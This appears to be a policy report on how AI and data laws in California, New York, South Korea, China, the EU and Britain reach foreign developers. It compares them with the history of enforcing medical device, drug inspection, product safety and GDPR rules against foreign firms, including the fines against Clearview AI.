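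SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of where the person or the computers are. That threshold is ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so a laboratory that posts a model's weights online for Californians to download seems to be deploying it. The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature passed it in 2025, applied to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which would include a model trained in Beijing and used in Manhattan.

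Size matters more than nationality in these laws. In California the fullest duties, including publishing a safety framework, fall on frontier developers whose annual revenue, counting affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A young Chinese lab that gives its models away may earn far less than that and owe only the lighter duties, just like an American start-up of the same size. Alibaba would easily pass the revenue test, so its duties would depend on whether any of its models had passed the computing threshold.

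California officials would have more trouble answering that question for a foreign developer than for a domestic one. They can demand records from a company in San Francisco and have a court order it to hand them over, but they would probably have to rely on a Hangzhou company's own estimate. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. The state can collect that from a company with American offices and bank accounts, but probably not from one that has neither and charges nothing for its weights.

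CSIS notes that a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state laws of this kind in court. If the task force succeeded against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the United States would lose rules that, at least on paper, bind both foreign and American developers, but would keep the 2026 federal measures, which fall mainly on American companies.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to foreign companies that serve Korean users. Among other things, it requires them to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, to label realistic synthetic images, video and audio, and to manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as health care and loan decisions. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, explains when a company without an office in Korea may have to appoint a domestic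 representative. It must meet one of three thresholds:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year

The requirement to appoint a domestic representative may also apply to a company that the Ministry of Science and ICT has fined for ignoring a correction or suspension order. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, expects the thresholds to catch only a small number of foreign firms, such as Google and OpenAI. In the EU, every foreign provider of a high-risk system must appoint a representative, regardless of the provider's size. A small foreign company that sells an image generator to Koreans therefore has the same labelling duties as a competitor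 in Seoul, but does not have to appoint anyone in Korea to answer for it.

The fines are also small. Breaking the labelling rules can cost at most 30 million won, which Mok converts to $20,400. For a company that just meets the total revenue threshold, that is 0.003 percent of a year's revenue, a thousandth of the share that the EU can take. The same maximum fine would take 3 percent of the revenue of a Korean start-up that earns 1 billion won. A flat fine of this size therefore matters to small local companies but is negligible for the multinationals they compete with.

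The ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. It therefore has no enforcement record yet that would show whether it treats domestic and foreign developers differently.

Korean companies expected South Korea's AI Basic Act to fall mainly on them. In January 2025, a month after the National Assembly passed it, Metro Seoul's *Starting the Preparation of Subordinate Regulations Amid Equity Controversy* reported complaints of "reverse discrimination". Industry representatives said that global technology companies had long used their foreign status to avoid Korean laws, and that the new duties might in practice bind only domestic developers. One welcomed the requirement that foreign companies appoint a representative, but doubted that it would change how those companies developed their products.

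Kim Kyung-man, the ministry official in charge of AI policy, answered that rules which did not apply to foreign companies would not apply to domestic ones either. But the Act already applies to foreign companies, and the industry was complaining about enforcement. If the ministry also dropped every rule it could not enforce abroad, companies in Korea would be subject only to the rules it could enforce against the foreign company that was hardest to reach.

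Mok reports that foreign companies have complaints too, finding the law uncertain and bad for innovation, and argues that Korea tends to favour local firms. Its "sender pays" rules on charges between networks benefited Korean telecoms companies, and many foreign internet companies moved their servers to neighbouring countries without such charges. By some accounts Korean users ended up with slower and less reliable service.

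### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model, use it in-house and sell it abroad without any duties under the Measures. An American company that downloads a Chinese model may get no benefit from China's assessment, unless the developer also offers the same model to the public at home. The American framework provides none either, because it exempts open models.

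Under Article 20, if a service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the national internet regulator can have other bodies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. Enforcement is harsher on foreign services than on domestic ones, because a Chinese company that breaks the rules can correct its service and stay in business. This is the reverse of the Korean worry. China can act against a foreign company that has no office or bank account within reach, because it controls the network through which the company would serve its users.

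Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, is the usual example of how the Chinese system burdens domestic firms. Baidu unveiled it on 16 March 2023 and at first let in only invited users. It opened the service to the general public on 31 August, about two weeks after the Measures took effect, when several other Chinese companies opened theirs. The approval process may not explain all of the five-and-a-half-month wait. Companies often begin with a limited release while they add computing capacity and fix mistakes, and Baidu had reasons to be careful with a product it had built quickly in response to ChatGPT.

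OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so ERNIE Bot had no authorised foreign competitor there. The delay could still have hurt Baidu abroad, where customers may already have chosen a competitor if a company's first product is months late. If a country copied China's duties but could not block foreign services, its own firms could lose users both at home and abroad.

### Copyright and the place of training

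Copyright is the clearest example of a rule that a developer can avoid by working elsewhere. Training a model usually involves copying enormous numbers of texts or images, and each country's copyright law governs copying within its borders. A developer that trains a model in London without the copyright owners' permission risks a lawsuit there. If it trains the model on rented computers in another country, British owners must seek a remedy under that country's law.

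Getty Images, which licenses photographs, tested this in a lawsuit against Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty claimed that Stability had infringed its copyright by training on millions of its pictures, but dropped that claim during the trial in 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

Getty kept a second claim, that Stability had in effect imported an infringing copy into Britain by making the finished model available there. British law forbids importing an "article" that is an infringing copy, such as a pirated disc. In November 2025 the High Court accepted that something intangible, such as model weights, could be an article. But it held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because the model does not store or reproduce the pictures it learned from. Getty won only a narrow victory on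 trade marks, over early versions of the software that sometimes put Getty's watermark on the images they produced. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal the infringing-copy ruling.

As the High Court read the law, copyright does not stop anyone from training a model abroad on British photographs and selling the result in Britain. This asymmetry is in the text of the law, but it favours training abroad, so British companies such as Stability benefit too. The case fits Fleischer's definition of arbitrage unusually well, since a developer can keep its staff, customers and product in London and change only the location of the servers. Stability need not have chosen the location for this reason. Companies rent computing power wherever it is cheap and available, and they benefit from the gap whatever their motive.

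The EU AI Act's copyright rule was written to avoid this problem. Article 53 requires model providers to have a copyright policy that covers owners' right to opt out of having their work used for training. Recital 106 adds that this duty applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying took place, so in effect the rule governs how a model is made, even abroad. The recital's stated reason is fairness, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU market by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's.

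The recital closes only part of the gap. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties themselves, and it is debatable whether the wording of Article 53 can extend EU copyright rules to a data centre in Virginia. The remedies also differ. Suppose that a developer in Lyon and another in California each train on the work of a photographer who has opted out. The Commission can fine either developer under the AI Act for lacking a proper copyright policy or failing to follow it, but the photographer can sue only the Lyon developer for infringement in a French court.

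## What happened when foreign manufacturers had an easier route?

Most AI laws are too new to show what happens when foreign firms have an easier route for years, but product law has a longer record. Australia is an unusually clear case because its government wrote the easier route into its rules and later calculated the cost.

### Medical devices in Australia

From 2002, an Australian company that made hearing aids could not sell them at home until the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), had certified its manufacturing. A German competitor could instead send the TGA a certificate from a European notified body. The route depended on where the factory was for all medical devices except two groups. Makers of the simplest devices, such as tongue depressors, assessed themselves wherever they were based, and all makers of a few high-risk kinds, including devices that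 contain medicines or animal tissue, needed a TGA certificate.

The impact statement for the reform, TGA's *Premarket assessment requirements for Australian manufactured medical devices* (2014), counted about 105 Australian manufacturers with TGA certificates. Over two financial years, their applications took an average of 256.5 days, while industry estimated the wait at a European notified body at about 12 weeks. That estimate came from companies that wanted the rule abolished, and European bodies do not publish their times, so the real gap may have been smaller. The TGA's average also fell from 308 days in the first year to 221 in the second.

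The TGA estimated that the requirements cost Australian makers A$28.33 million a year. Most of that, A$24.92 million, came from products reaching the market late. Europe did not accept an ordinary TGA certificate, so makers exporting there also had to either pay for a European assessment or ask the TGA for extra certification under a mutual recognition agreement, which took more time and money.

However, the foreign route was less easy than the complaints suggested. The TGA calculated that letting local makers use European certificates would save them A$15.83 million a year, but that they would lose A$9.71 million of this because the TGA audited about 30 percent of applications that relied on those certificates, and the audits also took time. The net saving of A$6.12 million did not include what the companies would pay the European bodies.

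The impact statement's closest measure of local makers' market share is their share of entries on the national register of devices, which had stayed at about 7 percent in recent years. If the rule had been driving them out of the market, their market share should have been falling. Entries don't measure sales, and the local share might have been higher without the rule, but there is no sign in this figure that foreign makers were steadily displacing Australian ones.

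The government announced the change on 15 October 2014, and it took effect on 5 November. According to the explanatory statement to the Australian Government's *Therapeutic Goods (Medical Devices) Amendment (Australian Manufacturers) Regulation 2014* (2014), the aim was to put Australian makers "on the same footing" as overseas ones. Hospital + Healthcare's *New Regulations Introduced for Australian Medical Device Manufacturers* reported that the responsible minister, Fiona Nash, said companies would no longer have to duplicate assessments to sell in both Europe and Australia. Industry had objected to the requirement since before it began, and the TGA had first consulted on dropping it in December 2008.

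Consumer groups, health professionals and hospital buyers were uneasy because the TGA would lose direct oversight of local factories. When the TGA issued a certificate itself, it could enter the maker's premises, attach conditions to the certificate or suspend it. Under the new rules a European body would hold those powers. The TGA replied that the extra risk was marginal and no greater than the risk Australians already ran with imports, which made up more than 90 percent of devices on the market. It could still review any device after sale and remove it from the register.

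The comparison with imports set a low standard, because the TGA had doubts about the European certificates. In 2014 it began to scrutinise the work of eight European notified bodies more closely, after a British Medical Journal investigation indicated that they had approved high-risk devices on minimal evidence (FDAnews' *TGA to Lift Extra Scrutiny of EU Device Notified Bodies*). Australia therefore gave domestic and foreign manufacturers equal treatment by moving its own onto a route that it felt it had to double-check.

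The *Review of Medicines and Medical Devices Regulation* (2015), published a few months after the change by an expert panel led by the pharmacist Lloyd Sansom, suggested a better way to guard against poor assessors. The panel wanted to keep several routes open, including European certificates, but thought auditing individual applications was slow. It proposed that Australia decide which European authorities supervised their notified bodies properly, accept certificates from those bodies without further audit, and continue to audit applications that relied on other certificates. It also wanted Australia to license private assessors at home, so that local makers who preferred a domestic certificate would not have to queue at the TGA.

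Much of the improvement eventually came from Europe. The EU tightened its rules and removed some notified bodies from its list, and the TGA relaxed its extra scrutiny. From 28 July 2021, the TGA let even the highest-risk kinds of device rely on European certificates, citing the EU's higher standards. Domestic and foreign manufacturers now had equal routes and faced stricter checks, but this depended on EU reforms that Australia did not control.

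### Britain's plan to accept foreign approvals

Britain has chosen to rely on foreign regulators more openly. After leaving the EU it created its own conformity mark, UKCA, but it continued to accept medical devices with the EU's CE marking, and will do so until June 2030 at the latest, according to the UK government's *Medical devices regulations* guidance. In July 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) confirmed that it would also set up "reliance routes" for devices approved by trusted regulators abroad. The law firm Burges Salmon lists Australia, Canada, the EU and the United States as the places covered. Devices would still have to be registered with the MHRA and meet some British requirements, such as labels in English.

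In the MHRA announcement, the health secretary, Wes Streeting, said it made "perfect sense" to use devices approved in countries whose safety rules Britain trusts, without red tape delaying them. The routes favour firms that seek approval abroad first, wherever those firms are based. A company in Leeds with American approval could use them just as a company in Boston could.

This may be why British makers have mostly asked for the plan. The UK MedTech Forum, a group of trade associations, wrote an open letter calling for a route based on approvals from trusted regulators, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Association of British HealthTech Industries (ABHI) also wants this route, as well as indefinite recognition of the CE marking, which the MHRA promised to consult on separately. Makers that already sell in Europe or America would have one fewer assessment to pay for.

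But ABHI also wants Britain to keep an effective system of its own that supports innovation and early access. It warns that without one, and with only a "checkbox approach" to foreign approvals, Britain could lose its standing in health technology. This is probably because British assessors would get less work and experience if most devices arrived with foreign approval. Start-ups with new kinds of device would then have no good way to get them approved in Britain. The MHRA's proposed answer is to reserve the UKCA route mainly for novel devices, including those that use AI, according to a guide by the law firm Ashfords, *MHRA proposals to accelerate access to medical devices* (2025).

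The plan affects AI directly because, as Burges Salmon notes, the MHRA reversed an earlier decision to exclude software cleared through the American "510(k)" process, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Sansom panel reported that only about 15 percent of 510(k) reviews referred to clinical data, and thought Australia should not accept such clearances automatically. Under the plan, a program that reads X-rays could reach British hospitals after being cleared in America as substantially equivalent to an older program, while a British competitor with a new kind of product would have to go through the fuller domestic route.

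### Medicines made abroad for Americans

The United States set the same rules for foreign and domestic drug manufacturers but enforced them unequally. A factory in Hyderabad that makes tablets for the American market must follow the same manufacturing standards as one in New Jersey. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks this mainly by inspecting factories, because testing a drug at the border cannot reliably establish its quality.

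The law did, however, require the FDA to inspect domestic manufacturers every two years, with no similar requirement for foreign ones, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet (2007). *Drug Safety* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows the result. The FDA estimated that it inspected domestic plants about once every 2.7 years. GAO calculated that, at its pace at the time, the agency would need more than 13 years to inspect every foreign plant on its list once.

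It was unclear even how many foreign plants were subject to inspection. The count was about 3,000 in one FDA database, while another showed that 6,800 had shipped drugs to the United States. The agency generally visited a foreign plant only if a company had named it in an application for a new drug, so a plant might be inspected once before it started selling and then not again for many years.

Foreign plants could also prepare for visits more easily, because FDA inspectors could arrive unannounced at domestic plants but did not do so abroad. Inspectors often had several plants to visit on one trip, which made it hard to stay longer if they found a problem. They sometimes had to rely on the company's own English speakers to translate. When they found serious faults, the consequences were mild. Between 2002 and 2007 the FDA sent 15 warning letters to foreign plants and generally did not restrict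 their exports to the United States.

In January 2008, while GAO was working on its report, the FDA began to investigate serious reactions in patients who had received heparin, a common blood thinner. The active ingredient came from a Chinese plant that the FDA had never inspected. It was contaminated with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheap substance that the standard tests of the time did not distinguish from heparin. An inspection might also have missed the contaminant, particularly if someone had added it before the material reached the plant. But an inspector could have asked where the raw material came from and how the plant checked its suppliers, which nobody could learn by examining a vial at the border.

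The gap narrowed over the following years. A 2010 GAO follow-up found that the FDA made 424 foreign inspections in fiscal year 2009, up from 333 two years earlier. That cut the time needed to inspect every foreign plant from 13 years to about nine, compared with 2.5 years for domestic plants. In 2012 Congress replaced the two-year rule with a risk-based schedule for both domestic and foreign plants. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) found that by 2015 the agency was making more inspections abroad than at home. In fiscal year 2023 it made 621 foreign and 444 domestic inspections. Foreign plants received 58 percent of inspections that year, the same as their share of plants registered to supply the American market.

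Even when the FDA did as many foreign inspections as domestic ones, the inspections still differed, because foreign plants usually knew when to expect them. The FDA planned to test unannounced inspections in India and China in early 2022. The pandemic delayed the trial, but by May 2024 it was under way, along with a trial of independent interpreters.

On 6 May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, and its commissioner, Martin Makary, promised to end the "double standard". Foreign plants had received up to 12 weeks' notice, according to *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025), an alert from the law firm Cooley. The FDA said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, across all the products it regulates, despite this notice. It also said it would clarify its policy on inspectors refusing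 hotels and transport from the companies they inspect.

The true difference could be smaller or larger than that comparison suggests. The FDA chooses many plants to inspect because it considers them risky, and if it chooses more selectively abroad, it will find more faults there. But advance notice probably let plants abroad hide some faults.

The new policy also needs enough investigators to carry it out. GAO reported in 2024 that investigators had generally been leaving the FDA faster than it could replace them, partly because of the travel, and that total drug inspections were 36 percent lower in 2023 than in 2019. The agency can avoid some trips by using reports from European regulators it trusts. American food law shifts part of the burden to importers by making them verify their foreign suppliers.

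### Did weak inspection move drug production abroad?

By March 2021, 73 percent of the plants registered to make active ingredients for the American market were outside the United States, as were 52 percent of those making finished drugs, according to *FDA & Foreign Mfg Inspections* by the trade association DCAT. Labour and other costs explain the move much better than the 13-year inspection interval does.

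In October 2019, Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug centre, told a House subcommittee about a World Bank study in which the wage index was as low as 8 for a Chinese maker of active ingredients and 10 for an Indian one, compared with 100 for a typical Western company. An earlier FDA report had estimated that making ingredients in India could cut costs for American and European companies by 30 to 40 percent. Woodcock also mentioned China's cheaper power and water and its lighter environmental rules, which are a regulatory advantage unrelated to drug inspections.

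Weak inspection saves a company money only if it then spends less on quality, whereas lower wages save it money however often inspectors come. A company planning a foreign plant for a new drug also had to expect at least one FDA visit. The FDA had been making more inspections abroad than at home since 2015, yet most registered plants were still overseas in 2023. This also fits the cost explanation, but it is weak evidence, since companies rarely close a working factory because inspectors come more often. Nobody seems to have used plant-level data to separate the two causes. Most likely, costs decided where the plants went, and weak inspection affected how carefully some of them were run.

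### Parcels sent straight to EU consumers

European lawmakers long assumed that foreign goods would pass through an importer. If a shop in Lyon orders 5,000 night lights from a factory in Shenzhen, the shop is the importer and has to check the maker's paperwork. If a parent orders one from the factory's page on an online marketplace, there is no importer in that sense. Safety requirements still apply to it, but the seller is out of regulators' reach and the customer is the only person in France who handled the purchase.

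The EU first responded with Regulation 2019/1020 on market surveillance. Since July 2021, Article 4 has required many kinds of product, including toys and electrical goods, to have a responsible firm or person in the EU before they can be sold there. This can be the manufacturer, an importer or an authorised representative. If there is none, the duty falls on a fulfilment company that stores and ships the goods from inside the EU. The regulation also treats an online offer aimed at EU consumers as a sale on the EU market, so a seller cannot argue that the sale took place in China.

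The General Product Safety Regulation of 2023, which has applied since 13 December 2024, extended the requirement to most other consumer products, such as furniture. Marketplaces must now register with the authorities and remove dangerous products within two working days of an order.

The responsible person's job under Article 4 is mostly paperwork. The person must confirm that the declaration of conformity exists, keep it available, answer the authorities and warn them about risks, but does not have to test anything, hold insurance or have enough money to pay a fine. A small company can therefore lend its name and address to hundreds of foreign sellers without ever seeing their goods. The 2023 regulation adds a duty to check regularly, where the risks warrant it, that the product matches its documentation and carries the right labels, but it does not require the person to get an independent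 safety test.

Test purchases suggest that many unsafe products get through. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, reported in February 2020 that 66 percent of 250 products bought on online marketplaces had failed safety tests. In 2024 Toy Industries of Europe, a trade association, bought over 100 toys from third-party sellers on such sites and found that 80 percent broke EU safety rules. In October 2025 the German testing organisation Stiftung Warentest reported that 110 of 162 products (68 percent) bought on Temu and Shein did not meet EU requirements.

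These percentages do not apply to all parcels, because the testers chose products that often cause trouble, such as chargers and baby toys. Toy Industries of Europe also represents companies that compete with the sellers it tested. Some products failed because they lacked labels. None of the three tests included a matching sample from ordinary European shops, so they cannot show how much worse direct imports are. The tests also differ too much to measure what the two regulations achieved. Still, a failure rate of two-thirds ten months after the 2023 regulation took effect gives little reason to think that naming a responsible person solved the problem.

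The number of parcels helps explain why. The European Commission counted about 4.6 billion low-value parcels entering the EU in 2024, roughly 12 million a day and twice as many as in 2023, and 91 percent of them came from China. Customs officers can open only a tiny fraction of them. In May 2023 the Commission proposed a customs reform that would make online platforms the "deemed importers" of what they sell to EU consumers, so that the importer would be a large company with something to lose instead of the parent in Lyon. In May 2025 it also announced a revision of the common framework for EU product laws, including wider use of digital product passports, which let inspectors look up a product's documents electronically. The passports will help inspectors find missing paperwork, but a charger with complete paperwork can still be dangerous.

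Liability may do more to change how representatives behave. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, people injured by its defective product will be able to claim compensation from the importer or the authorised representative, or from the fulfilment company if there is neither. A representative that might have to pay for damage from a house fire has a reason to check the charger's components, or at least to buy insurance from a company that will check them.

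### What carries over to AI

Australia's experience with certificates applies to AI almost unchanged. A government that accepts a foreign certificate for hiring software has to judge whether the foreign assessor did the work, as the TGA did with hearing aids. The Sansom panel's answer was to vet the assessors and the authorities that supervise them, partly by looking at their record. That would be harder for AI, because few assessors have a record yet. The experience with liability also applies, because the new directive counts software as a product. Under the AI Act, a representative is mostly liable for its own failings, but under the directive it could also face claims for harm that a foreign provider's commercial software causes.

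Drug factory inspections resemble oversight of the risks that arise while AI is being developed. A regulator can't learn from a vial how a factory checks its suppliers, just as it can't learn from a chatbot's answers how well the developer guards the weights or what the staff do with unreleased versions. Dangers in the product itself are easier to test for in AI than in drugs. A drug factory can spoil one batch in a hundred, but every copy of a given set of weights is identical, so a regulator that tests one copy thoroughly learns something about all of them.

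Foreign inspection also needs the host country's consent. The FDA has offices in India and China, but it is far from clear that either the Chinese or the US government would let foreign officials inspect a leading AI laboratory unannounced.

An AI regulator would have much less trouble finding the firms it oversees. The FDA did not know whether it had 3,000 or 6,800 foreign plants to inspect, and European customs officers face billions of parcels. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, could send its first questions to just over 30 providers. That advantage shrinks after a developer publishes a model's weights, because thousands of people can then modify and repost them.

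The biggest difference between physical goods and AI is control at the border. The FDA can stop a shipment from a plant that refuses inspection, and a customs officer can at least open a parcel, but downloads don't pass through customs. A government that wants similar leverage has to find it in payments, app stores, cloud companies or the websites that host models. A foreign company that sells subscriptions depends on several of these, much as a drug maker depends on its shipments getting through. A developer that releases its model weights for free may need only a website to host them, and under the AI Act that website does not take on the developer's duties the way a fulfilment company can take on a foreign toy maker's.

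## How well is the GDPR enforced against firms outside Europe?

Since 2018 the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied to foreign firms that reach Europeans only over the internet, so its regulators have spent years on a problem that AI regulators are just starting to face. They can put real pressure on a foreign company that has a European subsidiary. Their fines have achieved very little against companies with no office, money or customers in Europe. Blocking a service or getting its app removed from app stores has sometimes worked better, but mostly with companies that wanted their users back.

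### Who falls under the law

Under Article 3(2), the GDPR applies to a firm with no establishment in the EU if the firm offers goods or services to people there, whether or not they pay, or monitors their behaviour there. A Canadian shop that quotes prices in euros and delivers to Belgium meets the first test. An advertising company in Texas that follows what Belgians read online meets the second. The European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of the EU's national data regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 3/2018* (2019) that such a firm must follow all of the regulation's provisions for that activity.

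Like the AI Act, the GDPR requires foreign firms to appoint a representative in the EU. Under Article 27, the appointment must be in writing, and regulators and members of the public can contact the representative. Public bodies are exempt, and so are firms that handle European data only occasionally and at low risk. Firms that fail to appoint a representative can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, and the maximum is twice as high for the most serious breaches of the GDPR.

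A company with its main office in an EU country deals mostly with that country's regulator, which leads the case on behalf of the others. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead regulator, even if it appoints a representative there. Each national regulator has to build its own case against it, so several may investigate the same conduct and face the same obstacles.

### Where enforcement stops

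The EDPB has commissioned two legal analyses of GDPR enforcement against firms outside Europe. *Study on the enforcement of GDPR obligations against entities* (EDPB, 2023) dates from 2021 but was published only in April 2023. *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (Kastlová, 2024) goes deeper into American law and examines what regulators can do about a firm with no establishment, representative or assets in the EU.

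The first obstacle comes during the investigation. A French regulator cannot inspect an office in New York without American consent, just as inspections of foreign drug factories need the host country's consent. It can ask for help from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American privacy enforcer, which has signed memoranda with the Dutch and Irish regulators. But the memoranda are not binding, and they cover only conduct that is illegal in both countries.

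The regulator can still fine a firm that doesn't cooperate. If the firm has a bank account in Paris, the regulator can try to collect the fine from it under French law. If everything the firm owns is in the United States, the regulator needs an American court to enforce the fine, and the attempt will almost certainly fail.

No treaty obliges American courts to collect European data protection fines. State law governs the recognition of foreign judgments, and by 2024, 29 states, including California and New York, had adopted a 2005 model law on money judgments that excludes "a fine or other penalty". In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court distinguished judgments meant to punish an offence against the public from those meant to give an injured person a remedy, and American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments of the first kind. A GDPR fine goes to the state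 and is meant to punish and deter, so Kastlová concludes that it is very probably unenforceable.

A French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia and threatened daily penalties. Yahoo asked American courts to declare the orders unenforceable. In 2006 a US federal appeals court dismissed the case, partly because the French court had never imposed a penalty, but called it "exceedingly unlikely" that any American court would enforce one.

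The same distinction leaves other ways to collect money from foreign companies. In 2001 an Arizona court enforced an order requiring a man to pay a Canadian securities regulator nearly $500,000 for the cost of investigating him, because the payment was not a punishment. A European regulator might be able to recover its costs in the same way. European citizens who win compensation at home would have a better chance in an American court than the regulator, but the court would first ask whether the company had enough contact with the European country to be sued there. Kastlová doubts that copying Europeans' details from public websites would count as enough contact.

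The two analyses disagree about whether the American act of state doctrine could help enforce GDPR fines in the United States. The 2021 study suggested that the doctrine seemed to allow for recognising foreign government acts. Kastlová calls this misleading. The doctrine stops American courts from questioning what a foreign government did on its own territory, but it does not make them collect that government's fines in California.

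Regulators get little more help from friendlier countries. *Report on international data protection enforcement cooperation* (Kastlová, 2026) draws on answers from 18 regulators in the European Economic Area or in countries whose data protection the EU recognises as adequate. The lack of any mechanism for enforcing decisions abroad was among the gaps they mentioned most often. The French regulator can assist a foreign one with an investigation only under a binding international agreement, and the Swiss regulator only if the other country would do the same. If cooperation is this limited among governments that trust each other's privacy laws, European regulators are even less likely to collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou through official channels.

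### A fine for having no representative

Locatefamily.com publishes people's names, addresses and telephone numbers, often without their knowledge. Europeans who wanted their details removed had nobody in the EU to contact. In May 2021 the Dutch regulator announced that it had fined the site €525,000 for not appointing an EU representative. It also threatened a further €20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €120,000.

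The Dutch regulator was still looking for a way to collect the money in late 2023, when the EDPB included its questions in Kastlová's assignment. The answer was discouraging because the fine is a penalty, American law has no similar duty to appoint a representative, and the regulator seems to have had trouble even establishing who runs the site. The case exposes a weakness in Article 27. The representative is supposed to make a foreign firm reachable, but if the firm does not appoint one, the regulator has to punish a firm it cannot reach.

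### Is the representative liable?

Regulators would have less need to pursue firms abroad if they could fine the representative for the firm's violations. The GDPR is unclear on whether they can. Recital 80, in its preamble, mentions "enforcement proceedings" against the representative if the firm breaks the rules, but no article makes the representative pay the firm's fines.

The EDPB's draft guidelines appeared to let regulators fine representatives. The final version changed the wording so that regulators can "initiate enforcement through a representative", according to Mondaq's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on the territorial scope*. A representative is directly liable only for its own duties, which are to keep records of the firm's data processing and to give regulators information. Mondaq expected the change to encourage more companies to offer the service, which would make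 it easier for firms to appoint a representative.

The High Court in London reached a similar conclusion in *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK* (2021). Baldo Sansó Rondón objected to his profile in a database that banks and other businesses use to screen customers for links to financial crime. World Compliance, an American company, ran the database, but Rondón sued its representative, LexisNexis's British risk business. Mrs Justice Collins Rice struck out the claim. She accepted that a representative does more than pass on letters, but held that if lawmakers had wanted it to answer for the foreign firm's breaches, they would have said so more clearly than in a recital.

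The ruling doesn't bind courts in the EU, and Spain has taken the opposite approach. Its 2018 data protection law allows regulators to impose GDPR measures on the representative jointly with the foreign firm. Elsewhere, appointing a representative gives the regulator a contact but no additional assets from which to collect a fine.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from websites and social media. Its customers, mainly police forces and government agencies, upload a picture of a person and get back other pictures of that person, with links to where they appeared. Most people in the database never agreed to be there. Several European regulators found this illegal, and five fined the company:

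| Country | Date | Fine | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete Italian data, appoint a representative |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop collecting, delete British data |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete Greek data |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 | Stop collecting, delete French data |
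| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders, with further penalties for not complying |

France imposed the extra fine because Clearview had not shown that it had obeyed the original order. In the Dutch case, the missing representative counted as a separate breach, according to the EDPB's summary. In 2023, Austria's regulator also found Clearview's conduct illegal but did not fine the company.

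The four EU countries' fines against Clearview total about €96 million. The Austrian privacy group noyb reported in October 2025 that Clearview had not challenged these decisions and was ignoring them. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) carried the group's statement that the company had not paid. Clearview said of the Dutch fine that it had no place of business or customers in the EU, that the GDPR did not apply to it, and that the decision was unenforceable. Kastlová's analysis suggests that the decision is unenforceable, at least in the United States.

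Clearview did appeal the British fine, and at first it won. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against regulators, agreed that Clearview's activities had the necessary territorial link with the UK. It still overturned the fine, because Clearview sold only to law enforcement and security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and to their contractors, and the tribunal held that the GDPR did not cover this kind of work for foreign governments (DLA Piper, *ICO v Clearview*, 2025; 11KBW, *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*). If that ruling had stood, a company could have collected images of British people's faces without being subject to the GDPR, as long as it sold only to customers of this kind.

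The Upper Tribunal reversed the main parts of this decision on 6 October 2025. According to the British regulator's notice, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (ICO, 2025), the tribunal found that Clearview's work is related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that selling to foreign governments does not take the company outside British data protection law. The judges sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified, and in December 2025 they gave Clearview permission to go to the Court of Appeal. By then, more than three and a half years after the fine, British judges had considered only whether the regulator had the power to impose it.

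The case matters for other companies abroad whose work affects British residents, but it will help less with Clearview itself. Even if the regulator wins every remaining stage, it will face the same American rule against collecting foreign penalties as its European counterparts when it tries to collect the fine.

On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and Austria has done so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act. If convicted, executives could face prison if they travelled to Europe. Prosecutors can also use the legal assistance treaties between the United States and EU countries, which Kastlová notes data regulators cannot use unless the breach is a crime. But prosecutors first have to take up the case, and extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime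 in both countries.

The decisions do not seem to have slowed Clearview's collection of images. The company had about 20 billion when Britain fined it in 2022, and by October 2025 it claimed more than 60 billion. It had already stopped serving the British police forces that had tried its software, but this made it harder to punish, because European governments could not threaten to cut off sales it was no longer making. They could act against its users at home, as Sweden's regulator did in 2021 when it fined the Swedish police for using the software.

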